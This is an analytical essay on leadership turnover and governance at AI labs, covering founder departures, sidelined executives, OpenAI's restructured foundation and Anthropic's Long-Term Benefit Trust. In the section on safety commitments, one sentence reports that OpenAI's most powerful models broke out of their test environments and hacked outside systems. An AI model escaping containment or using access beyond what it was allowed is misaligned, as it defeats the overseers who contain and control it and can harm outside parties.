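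Hardly anyone followed Elon Musk out of OpenAI. His leverage was his funding, which OpenAI replaced with money first from Reid Hoffman and then from Microsoft. Musk didn't found xAI until 2023, when he recruited 11 co-founders, many from Google and its DeepMind lab.

### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. He, his sister Daniela and five others from OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). Other colleagues went with them, and Anthropic raised $124 million that spring.

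Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that the group left OpenAI because it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust. Others often say the group left because of safety, or because it disliked OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied having objected to the Microsoft investment or to selling products as such.

Amodei concluded in private notes from his time at OpenAI that the problem with the company was Altman himself, according to Farrow and Marantz, who obtained the notes for their New Yorker investigation. One episode concerned a promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Amodei found that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft would let Microsoft block a merger, which could make the promise impossible to keep. By his account,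 Altman denied that the clause existed, even after Amodei had read it aloud to him.

OpenAI's internal memo from 2019 confirms that the clause existed. The conversation is harder to verify. The notes were written closer to the events than any testimony in 2026, but they record only one side of a quarrel.

According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei also wanted more power and wanted Brockman fired. This doesn't contradict the notes, because a research chief who distrusts his bosses and thinks the technology is dangerous will probably want more authority himself. Even he would find it hard to say how much of that was ambition. The weakest explanation for the group's departure is that they objected to commerce, because Anthropic has since raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing.

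### Sutskever and Murati

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a researcher from OpenAI. Sutskever said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and it would do nothing else until then. Although he hasn't said so, the plan looks like a response to his experience at OpenAI, where commercial products had brought in investors and staff with a lot to lose.

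Murati resigned in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her "own exploration". Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a research vice president, announced soon afterward that they were leaving. When Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, she had hired about 30 people from OpenAI, Meta and the French lab Mistral.

Her testimony shows that she distrusted Altman, but not that she left because of it. She helped reinstate him and then worked for him for another ten months. The chance to run her own company may have mattered as much.

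Murati also made sure that her board could not remove her as OpenAI's had removed Altman. At Thinking Machines, her board vote outweighs all the others combined. This leaves the board with little power to check her, although she argued publicly in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

### Whether the new labs kept their founders

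Safe Superintelligence lost one of its founders, Daniel Gross, within about a year of its founding. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it instead hired Gross, who was then Safe Superintelligence's chief executive. Sutskever replaced him. Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in the company in July 2026.

Andrew Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines, moving to Meta in late 2025. He was leaving Meta by September 2026, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026).

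The break with Zoph was much more hostile. On January 14, 2026, Murati posted that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph, its chief technology officer. An hour later, Drew reported, Fidji Simo announced that OpenAI had hired him, his co-founder Luke Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz. Murati told her staff that she had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". In a memo to OpenAI's staff, Simo wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that she had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns.

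Both sides agree that Murati fired Zoph, but they disagree about why. Simo also said that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". If that included Zoph, he was dealing with a competitor well before he told Murati he might leave, which could have angered her whatever else he had done. Neither company has published evidence that would settle the matter. In 2023, Murati had objected to the way OpenAI's board dismissed Altman with a brief, damaging accusation, and her accusation against Zoph was just as brief.

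Her decision held because nobody at Thinking Machines could overrule her, but at least two more researchers were reportedly leaving by the next day. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money, and suggested that Simo may have wanted to disrupt the startup's fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs can't match the cash salaries at Meta or OpenAI, their shares are riskier, and they may struggle to get enough chips. Zoph left OpenAI after about five months, according to a Verge article republished in techyes' *Barret zoph openai thinking machines lab*.

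Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* listed chief scientist John Schulman as the only key founder besides Murati still at Thinking Machines. It overlooked Lilian Weng, who stayed until July. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Weng resigned, writing that stress and workload had pushed her beyond what her health could sustain, and that OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was rejoining it.

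Turnover at xAI was higher still. Six of Musk's 11 co-founders had left by February 2026, when SpaceX, his rocket company, took over xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that only two remained by March 16. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that both had gone by March 28.

Not all of these departures were protests. Co-founder Jimmy Ba thanked Musk warmly and promised to stay close to the team, and eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* suggested that the merger would lead more founders to cash in their stock. Some founders may have been forced out. Musk said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

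Anthropic is the exception, as all seven co-founders named in its October 2026 prospectus still work there. Ben Mann has also been there since the founding, but the prospectus does not count him among the founders or the group that will control a majority of the votes after the listing, according to Dina (2026) in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

The table counts each company's leader among its founders. It includes OpenAI for comparison.

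| Lab | Founded | Founders | Still there | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2015 | 11 | 3 | August 2024 |
| Anthropic | January 2021 | 7 (8 with Mann) | 7 (8 with Mann) | October 2026 |
| xAI | 2023 | 12 | 1 (Musk) | March 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 3 | 2 (Sutskever, Levy) | July 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 6 | 2 (Murati, Schulman) | July 2026 |

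The title "founder" is loosely defined, and companies can decide late who gets it, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But Anthropic's record is hard to attribute to luck. If each of its seven founders had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would stay for five and three-quarter years would be 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. Their decisions weren't independent, since two are siblings and all seven had already left one company together, so the chance that they would all stay was higher than this.

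Money partly explains why Anthropic's seven founders have stayed, since Lichtenberg values each founder's stake at about $14 billion. But xAI was also worth a lot, and its founders left. Anthropic's founders also share wealth and control unusually evenly. The largest stake is only about 5% bigger than the smallest, and Dario Amodei's is not the largest. After the listing, the seven will jointly decide how to cast 50.1% of the shareholder votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will take over if enough of them leave. This gives them another reason to stay, but it can't explain why they stayed before the listing.

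Anthropic has so far avoided the breakups that the other labs went through. It has not yet been tested by a serious disagreement among its founders about who should lead.

### Whether departures discipline leaders

In theory, the risk that talented people will leave discourages leaders from mistreating or misleading them. The staff's threat to leave in November 2023 shows how strong this pressure can be, but it helped the chief executive against the board that was trying to restrain him.

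When people leave one at a time, their leader can often replace them. Musk lost every co-founder he had recruited to xAI and responded by reorganizing the company around speed. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). If the departures contributed to that, they hurt him, but he had the money to buy another team, and there is no sign that he gave up any control to keep the old one.

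Rival labs put pressure on the companies their founders left, though not necessarily to be more careful. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

Altman's reputation did not stop people from returning either. Zoph, Metz and Weng all left a company run by one of his best-informed critics to work for him again. They may not have believed the criticism, or they may just have cared more about pay, computing power or the work. Leaders have to compete on those things, but the departures give them much less reason to be candid with a board.

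### Whether departures remove the people who might have restrained them

There is better evidence that departures remove dissenters. Amodei, Sutskever and Murati supplied much of the written case against Altman, and by the end of September 2024 none of them worked at OpenAI. Hirschman feared this would happen where leaving is easy.

The Anthropic split may have hurt OpenAI's board. If Amodei had still been running research in November 2023, the directors might have had an internal successor with a following among the staff and no wish to see Altman return. Instead they had to approach him as the head of a competitor. But he might not have lasted until 2023, and his dispute with Brockman suggests that plenty of OpenAI's staff would have opposed him too.

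It's less clear how much restraint OpenAI lost when its critics left, because they had achieved little while there. Amodei's objection didn't remove Microsoft's veto over mergers, and Sutskever and Murati helped reverse Altman's dismissal, which their own evidence had supported. Leaving can also give a critic more influence later. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and returned in 2026 as a director of the nonprofit that controls it.

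Critics keep leaving Anthropic as well, even though its founders have stayed. In February 2026, safety researchers publicly quit both Anthropic and OpenAI within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger kept his job, so a senior employee at Anthropic can evidently say this without having to leave.

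Some dissenters may not have left their labs by choice. A former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank is suing the company, claiming that it fired him after he raised safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The claim is unproven, but if it is right, counting resignations understates how many dissenters the labs have lost.

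## AI leaders removed or sidelined by their own superiors

At most large technology companies, the board appoints the chief executive, who chooses the other leaders, including the head of AI, usually without consulting staff or investors. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, can replace the head of its AI lab by sending a memo. He also works at the company full time and controls the lab's budget and computers, so he is much less likely to be forced to reverse a decision than OpenAI's directors were in November 2023.

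A chief executive can sideline an AI leader without firing them by putting a new manager above them, or by setting up a rival unit and giving it the best hires and most of the computing power. The chief executive can also offer them a title that sounds just as important but comes with fewer staff, often "chief scientist". Someone who has agreed to leave may spend a few months as an adviser first, so that the departure looks planned. These arrangements make it hard for outsiders to tell a demotion from a real change of interests.

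### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofits, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They reportedly believed no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

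DeepMind's leaders had little leverage over Google, which owned the lab, supplied its computers and covered its losses. They could have threatened to resign, but the code and models would have stayed with Google. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in control before they took investors' money, whereas DeepMind's founders were seeking a similar arrangement after Google had bought the lab.

In August 2019, Bloomberg reported that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman was on leave. DeepMind said he was taking time out after ten hectic years, and that December he moved to a policy job at Google. More than a year later, in January 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after staff complained of bullying. The companies then confirmed the investigation and said he no longer managed large teams. Suleyman apologized and accepted that he had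 driven people too hard.

The first official explanation for why Suleyman lost his duties left out the main reason, which the public learned 17 months later. Nothing suggests that he lost them because of the independence talks.

### Google moves Dean, then Hassabis

Google had a second AI lab, Google Brain, which competed with DeepMind for researchers and computing power. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Pichai merged the two into Google DeepMind to speed up the company's work on AI. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. He had a large technical role but did not run the new lab.

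On August 5, 2026, Hassabis got a similar title, becoming chief scientist of Alphabet and chair of Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, so the lab no longer has its own chief executive. Dean left Google at the same time to start a public benefit corporation called Discovery Loop with several colleagues. Google will invest in it and supply its cloud computing, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

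In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as Hassabis's choice. Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing such a role.

Employees gave a less flattering account in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next major model, had missed three release dates, which engineers blamed on the company not giving AI coding enough priority. One engineer said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Others saw a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

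The engineer's claim about reporting lines is plausible, because Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". Hassabis may well have wanted to give up management, and Pichai may have been glad to let him. Either way, the autonomy Google promised in 2026 depends on Pichai's goodwill, because DeepMind never got the legal structure that would have protected it.

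### Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft

After Meta's Llama 4 models had a poor reception in April 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs that June. He put it under Alexandr Wang, whom he had recruited from Scale AI when Meta invested $14.3 billion in that company. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in 2013, kept his title of chief scientist but was soon reporting to Wang. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in the new organization, including some at FAIR. LeCun announced in November that he was leaving to start a company.

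A scientific disagreement contributed to this. LeCun had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Zuckerberg wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google, which required better language models soon. Meta said it would partner with LeCun's company, and LeCun thanked Zuckerberg on leaving. In January 2026, however, LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced in research and that nobody should tell a researcher like himself what to do. He also said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4, so LeCun was probably not the main target of the reorganization.

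Apple took responsibilities away from John Giannandrea, its AI chief, in stages. In March 2025, after Apple delayed an improved version of its assistant Siri, Bloomberg reported that chief executive Tim Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to develop products and had put another executive in charge of Siri. In December, Apple announced that Giannandrea would step down and advise the company until he retired in spring 2026. It did not mention any loss of confidence. His successor, Amar Subramanya, reports to Apple's head of software, whereas Giannandrea had reported to Cook.

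The same month, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the teams working on AI models, chips and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, a veteran of the company's cloud business. He also announced that Rohit Prasad, who had led the work on models, was leaving. Jassy praised Prasad and described the new structure as a way to develop the technologies together.

At Microsoft, Suleyman lost responsibilities for a second time. He had run its consumer AI business since 2024, but in March 2026 Nadella gave the Copilot assistant to another executive and left Suleyman to develop new models. Microsoft said this would let him concentrate on superintelligence. He may have wanted the change, but it left him with far fewer products to run. He kept his title, and Gizmodo still described him as chief executive of Microsoft AI that August.

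### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI lost three of its most senior executives within about five weeks in the summer of 2026, for different reasons. The changes began in April, when Fidji Simo, who ran its products and business, went on medical leave. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) describes a memo under which Greg Brockman took over her product teams, Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, took on most of Lightcap's duties.

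Simo's illness got worse during her leave, and she became a part-time adviser in July. Lightcap lost his post as chief operating officer in April and announced on August 11 that he was leaving OpenAI to "start something new". He said he believed in the company more than ever (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). Nobody has shown that he was forced out of the company.

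Dresser's exit two days later looks much more like a dismissal. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman had phoned to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end. Publicly, OpenAI (2026) announced that she would leave "to pursue other opportunities", and she wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave". OpenAI named her successor, Dali Rajic, in the same announcement, so it had probably been recruiting for a while.

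An anonymous source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), that the departures were a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That description doesn't fit well with Dresser's results. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers had risen 32% in July alone, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). One good month doesn't prove she was right for the job, but the source may have been repeating the winning side's account.

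Brockman gained from each change. Parekh, summarizing a report by The Verge, writes that Brockman took over product first and then nearly the whole commercial operation, and that he answers only to Altman. The board took away Brockman's seat and chairmanship in 2023, and he has regained neither, but he now runs more of the company than he did then. If the directors ever want to replace Altman again, Brockman is the obvious person to take over quickly, though he resigned within hours the last time they did it.

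### Why none of this caused a revolt

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. Nothing similar happened in these cases, although two of the leaders were among the most admired scientists in the field.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Meta, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's public standing | Famous, with much of the credit for ChatGPT | Turing Award winner | Nobel Prize winner | Little known outside the industry |
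| What staff owned | Units they couldn't freely sell | Listed shares | Listed shares | Private shares, after a recent buyout |
| Offer of jobs for the whole team | Yes, from Microsoft | None known | None known | None known |
| What the leader wanted | To return | To start a company | To stay as chair, by his account | To start a company (Lightcap) |

Equity probably made the biggest difference. Alphabet's shares fell 4% after the news about Hassabis and Dean, according to Euronext. A Google employee with $1 million in vested shares lost about $40,000 on paper but could still sell the shares. OpenAI's staff couldn't easily sell their units in 2023, so they had more reason to act together to save the company. A walkout by AI researchers would hurt Google, Meta or Apple, but each company's other businesses would still support its share price.

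At OpenAI in 2026, staff had a lot to lose from a revolt. Two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million in the recent buyout, and the company was planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion. Altman, whom staff had rallied around in 2023, was also still in charge.

Many outside employers were hiring, but they hired people one at a time. In one week that June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. One employee told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for labs that were about to go public. Researchers who could get better jobs on their own had little reason to organize a letter, and those who left couldn't sign one. Google also gave some staff large retention bonuses, which made collective action less likely.

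Neither Hassabis nor Dean asked staff to revolt or demand his return. Hassabis wrote that he had total confidence in Kavukcuoglu, and Dean had funding from Google for his new company. DeepMind's employees weren't sure whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted, and some thought he had long been absent from the work on Gemini. His public standing was therefore a poor guide to how many people would have risked their jobs for him.

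Google's staff have organized over what the company does with its technology. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They made up about 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce of more than 180,000, whereas about 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the staff letter there in 2023.

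### Safety commitments that depend on one person

People often trust an AI company's safety promises because they believe a particular executive will insist on them. The chief executive can move that person at any time, and these cases suggest that neither staff nor investors will prevent it. A successor may keep the promises. Kavukcuoglu told staff that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, though nobody below Pichai can hold him to that.

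Keeping the executive in place isn't enough either. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, while Hassabis was still running DeepMind, and he co-signed the blog post explaining the new principles. The Pentagon deal also came before he stepped back. Perhaps he agreed with both decisions, or accepted them to protect something he cared about more. Either way, people who counted on his position to keep DeepMind's work out of weapons were also relying on him to make that a priority.

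Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing internally against the defense work and approached Jeff Dean, a senior ally, for support. Turner resigned in June. Dean left in August, so any support he gave from inside the company would have been brief.

Four people responsible for safety also left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to Axios: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment. Wired reported that the teams working on alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization, just as those models had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. The departures don't prove that OpenAI cared less about safety, and it paused some training that August. But newcomers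 may not know which informal promises their predecessors had obtained, or from whom.

A promise is more likely to survive a reorganization if someone the chief executive can't reassign has the right to enforce it. Some of DeepMind's London staff are trying to get that right through a union, which they began organizing in May 2026 after the Pentagon deal. Google has declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. In those talks, the two sides have already disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

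## Whether AI companies can govern themselves, and how their boards can be designed

Six months after leaving OpenAI's board, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman argued that nobody should rely on AI companies to govern themselves. Both had joined hoping that OpenAI's structure could be a model for other labs. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, an essay for The Economist, still thought the structure had been worth trying, but concluded that it hadn't worked. Their argument has four steps:

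1. OpenAI had an unusually strong internal check, a nonprofit board that controlled the business and had a duty to the mission.
2. The check failed under commercial pressure.
3. Such checks therefore can't reliably withstand that pressure.
4. Governments therefore need to regulate AI companies.

### How much one failure proves

Toner and McCauley generalize from OpenAI by treating it as the best case. They wrote that "if any company could have successfully governed itself", it would have been OpenAI. They reason that if the strongest check failed there, weaker checks at other companies should fail too.

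OpenAI's board was powerful mainly in law. The four directors who fired Sam Altman had no staff of their own and no successor willing to defend them, and the company's only supplier of computing power wanted him back. A board with weaker legal rights but better preparation might have held out longer, so OpenAI was not clearly the best case for self-governance.

Without that assumption, the crisis is one failure in one trial. Someone who doesn't know how often such checks work might start by putting the chance of success at one in two. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating chances from few trials, would then lower it to (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or one in three. That is a real drop, but a better design could still have a considerable chance of success.

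Another reply is that the directors caused their own defeat through avoidable mistakes, such as not holding an inquiry first. This weakens the claim that commercial pressure alone defeated them. But it is a weak defense of self-governance, because a safeguard isn't reliable if it depends on a handful of people making no serious mistakes over one weekend. A check that fails one time in five isn't good enough for a company whose products could cause a catastrophe.

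The last step also assumes that governments would do better. Writing for IAI, Landemore and Tasioulas agreed that accountability is too important to leave to directors the companies appoint, but they had even less faith in the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". They wanted a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity. Regulators also know less about the technology than the companies do, and they answer to politicians with interests of their own. At Nvidia, a president pressed the board to take back a chief executive while the board's inquiry was still under way.

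Still, a law has an advantage over a board because it applies to every company. If a legal limit on OpenAI's work had also applied at Microsoft, OpenAI's staff could still have moved there in 2023 for the pay or to follow Altman, but not to escape the limit.

Regulation can also make boards stronger. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* describes a talk in which Toner proposed systems for reporting incidents and outside "AI auditors", so that companies don't grade "their own homework". Both would give directors information that hadn't passed through the chief executive. So the evidence supports Toner and McCauley's claim that self-governance isn't enough, but not the stronger claim that internal checks are useless. OpenAI's restructuring combined regulation with internal checks, because state officials insisted on many of the powers the nonprofit now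 has.

### OpenAI since October 2025

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring, which gave both officials leverage. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds a 26% stake in the business. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation can still appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

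Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published her conditions on October 28, 2025. The main ones, several of which also appear in California's agreement, were:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays within the foundation. It can require safeguards or stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
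- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information that its directors get.
- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not on the company's board.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The fourth condition helps explain Christiano's appointment in September 2026. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who wasn't on the company's board, and Christiano joined Kolter as the second. OpenAI didn't have to choose a critic, though, so the appointment still counts in its favor.

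Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that these terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she worried about the many directors who serve on both boards, saying "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." A director on both boards has to consider shareholders' returns for the company and may also have to decide for the foundation whether the company has gone too far. Only two of the eleven directors serve on just one board, so they can object but don't have enough votes to win on their own.

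Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can stop the release, but if it does nothing, that decision stands.

The foundation's stake also creates a problem. OpenAI's lawyer valued it at about $200 billion at the 2026 trial, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the foundation about $20 billion. Its directors could honestly believe that upsetting investors also harms the mission, because it leaves less money for the foundation's work.

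### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, lets people with no financial interest in the company choose most of its directors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 before its share sale, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A is for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
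| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

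The Trust elects four of the board's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' single share holds a majority of that vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), one of the Trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement.

The founders needed the special share because they own little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder has about 240 million shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. The company would then have about 17 billion shares, and the seven founders together would own roughly 10% of them.

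If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. If 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, for example, 60% of the founders' votes do too, so the public shareholders in effect decide. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody could replace the whole board in one election.

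The Trust has seats for five trustees and had four when Anthropic filed. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair because Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants from trustees, and none of the four is mainly known for it.

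Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Zinner reports that they have to tell the board's nominating committee in advance whom they plan to appoint. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He added that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or make the trustees less independent.

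*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the filing, the Trust's trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Shortly before the filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could also block important decisions, on terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed.

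In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that the charter then in force required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees could then presumably try to stop the action through the directors they had elected. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power over releases.

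### Who can overrule the Trust

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It didn't say how large, and some critics feared Amazon and Google might eventually hold enough shares to do it. Amazon now owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their stock is nonvoting.

The power to overrule the Trust seems to have moved to insiders. An ordinary change to a Delaware company's charter needs the board's approval before shareholders vote, and the Trust elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Employees presumably take part through their Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports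 that the trust agreement and the founders' agreement are now public as exhibits to the filing, so outsiders can read the rules after three years of guessing at them.

This design addresses a concern in research on companies with a social purpose. In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described an "amoral drift". Even shareholders who care about the public may sell to a bidder who plans to put profit first, because each knows that their few shares won't decide the outcome. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) applied the idea to AI labs. At Anthropic, a bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still have neither a majority of the general vote nor any say over the Trust's directors.

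Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds less protection. Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. People its AI might harm can't sue under this law unless they own that much stock. Courts also defer to directors who have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest.

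### The same crisis at both companies

Suppose the overseers at each company decide they can no longer trust its chief executive. They vote to remove him, and within two days nearly all the staff threaten to leave unless he returns.

To dismiss Altman, the directors of OpenAI's foundation would act through the company's board, where many of them also sit. If the company's other directors refused, the foundation could replace them. As in 2023, Altman, the staff and the investors would have no legal power to reverse the decision.

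The foundation would then have to resist pressure to back down. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so it could again offer the staff somewhere to continue their work. Brockman, the obvious successor, might resign again. If the company lost a quarter of its value, the foundation would lose about $50 billion. OpenAI would have to notify the attorneys general before making any settlement that significantly changed its governance. This would make it harder for Altman's supporters to get such a settlement over a weekend, but it wouldn't stop engineers from leaving.

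Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They would need four directors to vote for it, and could replace any of their own directors who refused. An empty seat could leave them short of votes. In early October, the Trust had still not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who had resigned in May, loops noted. Only three of the six directors in office were therefore the Trust's, which is not a majority. Even if the Trust filled all four of its seats and four directors voted for dismissal, Amodei would lose his job but stay on the board, because the trustees can't remove directors elected by the founders' share.

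If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff and founders could then overrule the Trust by voting, an option OpenAI's staff didn't have. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, which would give staff a reason to stay and vote. In Hirschman's terms, the vote and the stock rule together would make voice more attractive than exit.

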